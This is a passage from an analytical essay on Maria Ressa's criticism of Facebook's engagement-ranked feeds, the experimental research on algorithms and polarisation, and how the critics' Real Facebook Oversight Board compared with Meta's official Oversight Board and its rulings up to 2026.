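Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) disputed how far the chronological result generalises. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election, and estimated that these cut users' views of untrustworthy news by roughly a quarter. Participants who kept the normal feed were therefore seeing less untrustworthy news than usual. The objection is a good one for exposure to misinformation, but it matters less for the experiment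 on like-minded sources, which changed the mix of sources directly. Guess and colleagues had already cautioned that a longer intervention, or one outside an election campaign, might produce different results.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign, without the company's cooperation. Showing people fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in the US population. The study is good evidence for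 Ressa's claim that feeds full of anger make people more hostile, though nobody knows whether the effect lasts or grows.

Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were almost 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts they had added while the algorithm was on. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

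That asymmetry might partly explain the null results from 2020, when researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. It also fits Ressa's view that the damage builds up through networks.

These experiments all took place in the US, and none tested friend-of-friend recommendations. They also changed the feeds of only a few people, so they can't measure what happens when a whole country's feeds change at once. There is little evidence from other divided societies, and some of it points the other way. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler, Bonneau and colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance, and those who left came to think worse of other ethnic groups.

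Ressa uses the Indonesian city of Ambon to show how little it takes for a society to turn violent when something constantly nudges people towards their worst selves. She says that in 1999 an accurate newspaper report about a grenade thrown into a mosque set off violence there between Muslims and Christians. However, no ranking algorithm was at work in Ambon. Research now gives decent support to her claim that ranking by engagement promotes anger, and some support to the claim that angry feeds increase hostility. Her claim that technology was the primary cause of division in the Philippines is a judgement from experience, and technology's effect is hard to separate from Duterte's.

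### Critic and fact-checking partner

Throughout this time, Rappler remained one of Facebook's fact-checking partners. Ressa told Hendrix in 2021 that she stayed because of Facebook's reach as a distributor of news. At the fact-checking conference in June 2024, she said that she had stepped away from Rappler's editorial side and did not handle the partnership with Meta, according to Poynter (2024).

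Meta pays its fact-checking partners, so Rappler was taking money from a company that Ressa, its chief executive, was attacking. There is little sign that this softened her criticism. The partnership also let Rappler keep reporting networks of accounts to Facebook, which was closer to the work she thought mattered.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme, starting in the US, and rely on notes written by users. Zuckerberg presented the change as a retreat from censorship. Ressa told AFP that he was wrong to call it a free-speech issue and that it was about safety. She warned of "dangerous times" and said that "online violence is real-world violence" (Women's Agenda, *'Online violence is real-world violence'*). At the same time, Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts, allowing users to refer to women as "household objects", according to Democracy Now!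 (2025). Ressa had particular reason to object, since Rappler's data showed that women in the Philippines were attacked online at least ten times as often as men.

Ressa puts moderation furthest downstream, but her alarm at the loss of fact-checking is consistent with that view. The programme was one of the few ways a judgement about facts could affect the ranking, because Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that its partners rated false. Without it, the feed would be closer to the one she had described. The change did not immediately reach the Philippines, and Rappler (2025) was still rating Facebook posts that year.

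### Her later statements

Ressa has since applied the same argument to AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, she announced a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, uses and behaviours that they would prohibit everywhere. She now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. In a Reuters interview carried in Folha de S.Paulo's *Ganhadora do Nobel da Paz pede regulação da IA* (2026), she said that AI had captured people's attention through social media, had then exploited their need for intimacy, and would take away their autonomy unless legislators acted. IT之家's *诺贝尔和平奖得主雷萨：如果不现在就限制AI，人类将失去自主权* (2026), a Chinese account of what appears to be the same interview, reports that she linked chatbots to the exploitation of intimacy and AI agents to the loss of autonomy. As with Facebook, she called regulation a matter of public safety rather than speech.

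She has also been building an alternative to the platforms. Rappler Communities, a phone app launched in 2023, lets readers talk to the newsroom and to one another. It runs on Matrix, an open protocol that no single company controls. Other Philippine news organisations have joined at Rappler's invitation, and IT之家 reported that Rappler planned to offer the model to newsrooms elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Ressa compares such spaces to the parks that cities build. The app goes further than anything the group asked of Facebook, because it does not depend on Facebook changing.

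The critics' group has little place in how Ressa now presents her work. In its description of her book *The Fight Back*, which came out in October 2026, the publisher blames technology platforms and AI for a crisis of truth and doesn't mention the group. Ressa still appears with Cadwalladr, however, who hosted her and the historian Yuval Noah Harari at London's Union Chapel ten days before the book came out. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) includes an extract from the conversation. Asked about 2016, Ressa said she had learned how free speech "could be used to pound you into silence – by design".

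## How Facebook and outside observers answered

By the time the Real Facebook Oversight Board launched, Facebook had complained about it privately. Brent Harris, the company's director of governance, contacted three people involved in funding the project, two people familiar with the matter told Solon. They said he claimed the group was undermining Facebook's own effort and helping conservatives who wanted that effort to fail, including some in the company's Washington policy unit. Facebook's spokesman, Jeffrey Gelman, confirmed the calls but described them as an appeal to people "working toward the same goal". Harris denied mentioning the policy unit.

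The worry had some basis. Breitbart and a coalition of more than 60 conservative organisations had attacked the official board as left-wing, and if critics on both sides had discredited it, Facebook might have gone back to deciding everything alone. But calling a critic's funders also puts pressure on the critic. Luminate publicly stood by the project, and its managing director, Martin Tisné, said he hoped the group would "strengthen the hand" of the official board.

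In public, Facebook dismissed the group's criticism as old and said that its own board, created after a year of worldwide consultation, would be a lasting institution with binding power. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, wrote in a tweet quoted by Abril that members of the "fake board" already had "large mouthpieces" and that "the real board will do the actual work".

Stone had a point about the work, because the official board might restore a post that Facebook had wrongly removed, and the critics could not. Platformer's *Facebook's Supreme Court arrives*, written when appeals opened in October 2020, made a good case for the board by explaining that people who lost posts or accounts had almost no recourse and that nobody could overrule Zuckerberg, who held a majority of the voting shares. Platformer also expected the board to give Facebook some public-relations cover, and doubted that it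 would make the platform feel fairer to ordinary users. The early figures supported that doubt, since users had submitted more than 20,000 cases by early December and the board had picked six.

Facebook's complaint about old criticism is less convincing. Ressa was indeed repeating criticism, and had been sending the company evidence since 2016, but she did so because she thought Facebook hadn't fixed the problem.

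### Media events and a welcome

Reporters noticed that the group had no authority. Axios wrote that its meetings looked "more like media events than deliberations on content decisions", and The Week's *Facebook critics launch their own oversight board as 'emergency response'* quoted The Verge as calling the group largely symbolic. The organisers would probably have agreed, since Cadwalladr openly wanted to be a nuisance to Facebook. If she was right that the company's crackdowns usually came "after the damage has already been done", it made sense to embarrass it early. But a group that depends on attention is tempted to overstate its findings, as this one later did in its Harms Reports.

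CJR's *Facebook's Supreme Court starts to hear its first cases* (2020) said that by December the "copycat board" was having some success drawing attention to the official board's limits, partly because those limits were "very real". This was a columnist's impression, and he offered no measure of the success.

Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian and a member of the official board, gave the warmest response. "The more the merrier," he told Solon. He thought it could only be good if both the critics and the official board exposed things Facebook shouldn't be doing. When he joined the official board, he wrote that there was "no excuse for not trying", according to CJR.

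Rusbridger's view implies a sensible division of labour, in which the official board could rule slowly on a few posts while the critics commented within hours on advertising or algorithms. But this arrangement would have required the critics to accept the official board as a legitimate partner, and some did not.

### Whether a company can build its own overseer

Zuboff called many members of the official board "fine people", but Computer Weekly reported that she thought it "fundamentally illegitimate" for a corporation to construct and fund its own oversight board. She said this could happen only because the law had left a void. Her argument would apply even if the members were unbiased and Facebook couldn't fire them, because Facebook would still have decided which questions they could rule on.

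Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, defended the official board. For *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), she spent hundreds of hours on interviews and research inside the team that was building it, without taking money from Facebook. She concluded that the board had great potential to give users a right to proper procedure when a platform moderates their posts. When the critics launched their group, she told Solon that the official board was shaping up to be "very independent and robust". She also called the group's name misleading, because it would not hear users' appeals.

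Legal scholars still disagree about Meta's Oversight Board. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes the board as a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator", whose decisions "technically bind no one". *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* compares the board with international human rights tribunals and concludes that it could become a "meaningful check on Meta". Such tribunals also depend heavily on governments' willingness to comply, and many governments do change their conduct after losing a case.

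Zuboff was right that "binding" meant Facebook had promised to comply, but in 2020 most users had no realistic alternative for outside review. The EU has since introduced some outside oversight through its Digital Services Act, which lets regulators fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. It also lets users take disputes over posts to certified outside bodies, but those bodies can't impose a binding settlement, so Facebook's promise went further on individual posts than the European law does.

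The Citizens assembled the critics' group with a philanthropist's money, and nobody elected its members, so one could apply Zuboff's test to them too. This matters much less, because they had no power over anyone's posts.

### The takedown of the group's websites

On 8 October 2020, Cadwalladr tweeted that both of the group's websites were down and posted two letters explaining why. *Real Facebook Oversight Board website down after trademark claims*, by Gonzales for Rappler, describes the letters. In the first, Facebook told the .com site's apparent host that the site violated Facebook's trademark. In the second, a hosting company called SupportNation told Cadwalladr that it was taking down the .org site for impersonating Facebook. Gonzales did not report who, if anyone, had complained about the .org site, and his article has no comment from Facebook.

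Facebook could reasonably have argued that the name would confuse people. It contained Facebook's trademark, Klonick had called it misleading, and a user looking for the official board could have ended up on the critics' site. But the site listed the group's members and its demands of Facebook, which an impersonator would be unlikely to do. American trademark law also generally allows critics to use a company's name to refer to the company. A web host can take a site offline in response to a complaint without a judge considering these arguments.

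The takedown probably helped the group more than it hurt it, because it brought useful publicity to a campaign that had promised to make noise. The Citizens put the material on its own website, and people replying to Cadwalladr accused Facebook of silencing a critic.

Gonzales' article doesn't mention that Ressa belonged to the group, which gave Rappler an interest in the story. It should have disclosed this, particularly because he followed the group's demands with a list of Facebook's new restrictions, and readers could easily have concluded that the demands led to the restrictions. The letters were public, so the main facts don't depend on Rappler's account.

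### The official board's first rulings

The official board published its first five rulings on 28 January 2021. It overturned four of Facebook's decisions and upheld one, according to Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions*. One case concerned an Instagram post for a Brazilian breast cancer campaign, which Facebook had removed for nudity. After the board selected the case, Facebook reversed the removal and asked the board to drop the case. The board refused and criticised the lack of human checks on automated moderation. In another case, the board sided with a user who had posted a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels to draw a parallel with current politics. The board also made nine policy recommendations, and Monika Bickert of Facebook promised clearer rules on COVID-19 misinformation in response.

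The Real Facebook Oversight Board condemned the rulings the day before they came out. It called the official board a "PR effort" and "oversight theatre". It said the board was run by handpicked experts on six-figure pay who heard cases in private, took too long and looked at single posts instead of "deep systemic flaws".

The group hadn't seen the rulings, so it was objecting to the process. The board reversed Facebook in four of the five cases, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it existed to whitewash the company. The reversals are weak evidence against the rest of the complaint, because the board could not yet hear users' appeals about posts Facebook had left up.

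### The Trump case

In January 2021, Facebook gave the official board a much bigger case. The company had blocked Donald Trump for 24 hours on 6 January, over two posts he made while his supporters were attacking the US Capitol, and made the suspension indefinite the next day. On 21 January it asked the board whether this was right.

In May, the Oversight Board agreed with Facebook in *Former President Trump’s suspension* that the posts broke the company's rule against praising people engaged in violence and that the risk justified suspending Trump. But Facebook's published rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. The board declined to choose a penalty itself, accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities, and gave the company six months to set one. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years from its original date, after which the company would assess the risk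 to public safety. In January 2023, Meta announced that it would let Trump return, with heavier penalties for repeat violations.

CJR reported that some observers thought the board was "punting", while others thought that following its rulings so closely gave it too much credit and distracted from the company's real problems. The first criticism seems too harsh, because inventing a penalty would have relieved Facebook of the duty to write a rule and apply it to everyone.

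On the critics' page, The Citizens wrote in April 2023 that Trump's reinstatement showed the "irrelevance" of the official board and that the board's ban had only been "disinformation delayed". The ban was actually Facebook's, and the board had told the company to replace it with a defined penalty. But the group was right that Meta made the final decision on his return.

The case also produced some of the best evidence for the group's demand that Facebook enforce its rules against politicians. Facebook had previously found five violations on Trump's page and removed the posts without restricting the account. In answer to the board's questions, it disclosed that reviewers or software had marked 20 other items as violations before the company cleared them. Facebook may have been right to clear some of them, but the board got figures that the critics could not have obtained with a public meeting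 or a stunt.

The board also recommended that Facebook examine how its design and policy choices might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election and to the violence. Those choices are close to what Ressa calls the upstream problem, and the board's request undercuts the group's claim that it could look only at single cases. But the recommendation was not binding, so Facebook could decide whether to investigate.

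### The pro-Duterte video

In July 2025 the official board took up a case from the Philippines that directly involved Rappler. After Duterte's arrest that March, a video of a protest in Serbia circulated on Facebook with added chants of "Duterte" and a patriotic Filipino song, so that it appeared to show supporters marching for him in the Netherlands. The original post received about 100,000 views. A user reported a reshared copy, Meta left it up, and the user appealed to the board.

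When the board announced the case, it noted that fact-checkers decide which posts to review and that, according to Meta, they had not rated this one. Rappler objected in a public statement that this made it sound as if fact-checkers had chosen to ignore the video. Rappler had published a fact check of one version on 13 March, and AFP and Vera Files had checked others. Rappler argued that people couldn't find every altered copy and that Meta was supposed to use its software to extend their ratings to similar posts. Rappler found more versions only after the announcement gave it new keywords to search for, and it then rated those too. It wanted Meta to treat all the versions as a coordinated campaign and take them down.

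The board's sentence was literally accurate, but Rappler was right about the impression it left. The Oversight Board's fuller account in its ruling, *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, attributed the missing rating to the number of posts in the queue and quoted Rappler's comment. It also found the video so close to ones already rated false that Meta should have labelled it the same way. The board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble ones fact-checkers have already rated.

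Rappler wanted the post removed, but the board let it stay because Meta's misinformation policy calls for removing only certain kinds of falsehood, such as those that risk imminent physical harm or mislead people about how to vote. The board said Meta should have added a "High-Risk" label, which the company uses for digitally altered media that could seriously deceive the public about something important.

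That label does little to limit a video's spread. People who try to reshare the post see a notice that someone may have altered the video, but Meta doesn't show the post to fewer users. Meta can do so when fact-checkers rate a post "false", so the missed fact check probably mattered more than the missing label. Meta had temporarily ranked the post lower outside the US, including in the Philippines, because its software flagged it as possible misinformation.

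The year before Rappler's complaint, Ressa had said that she did not handle the partnership with Meta, so the complaint is not evidence that she had changed her mind about the official board. Still, Rappler, which she leads, used a process that the critics' group had dismissed as theatre, and got a better account of its work as a result.

### The two bodies since then

The official board is still operating and now takes more kinds of cases. In its five-year review, it reported that Meta had complied with its rulings and publicly answered its recommendations (Particle.news, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*). The board also planned to begin reviewing account bans in 2026. By June it had raised "due process concerns" about how Meta handles them (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

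Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). That number is often a poor guide to the board's influence, because a refusal counts as a response and some recommendations matter far more than others.

After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure whether its election work succeeded and to share the results. In a statement on 20 October 2026, the board said that Meta still had no such public metrics (Oversight Board, 2026). It cited counts of ads stored and accounts removed, which show how much the company did but not how well it worked.

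The statement followed two new failures by Meta, which had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The board thought Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings mistake, and asked why the movement wasn't in a programme that guarantees human review for important accounts.

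The critics' group worried about Brazil before the official board did. In January 2022, it and the campaign organisation Avaaz warned of a "January 6th-like event fomented on Facebook" there. On 8 January 2023, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The group was right about the kind of event, but Facebook's share of the blame is harder to establish because the organisers also used other services, including Telegram and WhatsApp.

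The group now appears to be dormant, though it doesn't seem to have announced that it has disbanded. Its last known public statement came in January 2025, when Meta was dropping fact-checking in the US. The group's spokesman, Ben Wyskida, said in Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) that members of the official board should "resign en masse" because Meta had sidelined and ignored them, but they stayed. The latest report on the group's own page is from July 2023, and the page still carries a request that Meta let researchers monitor the 2022 elections.
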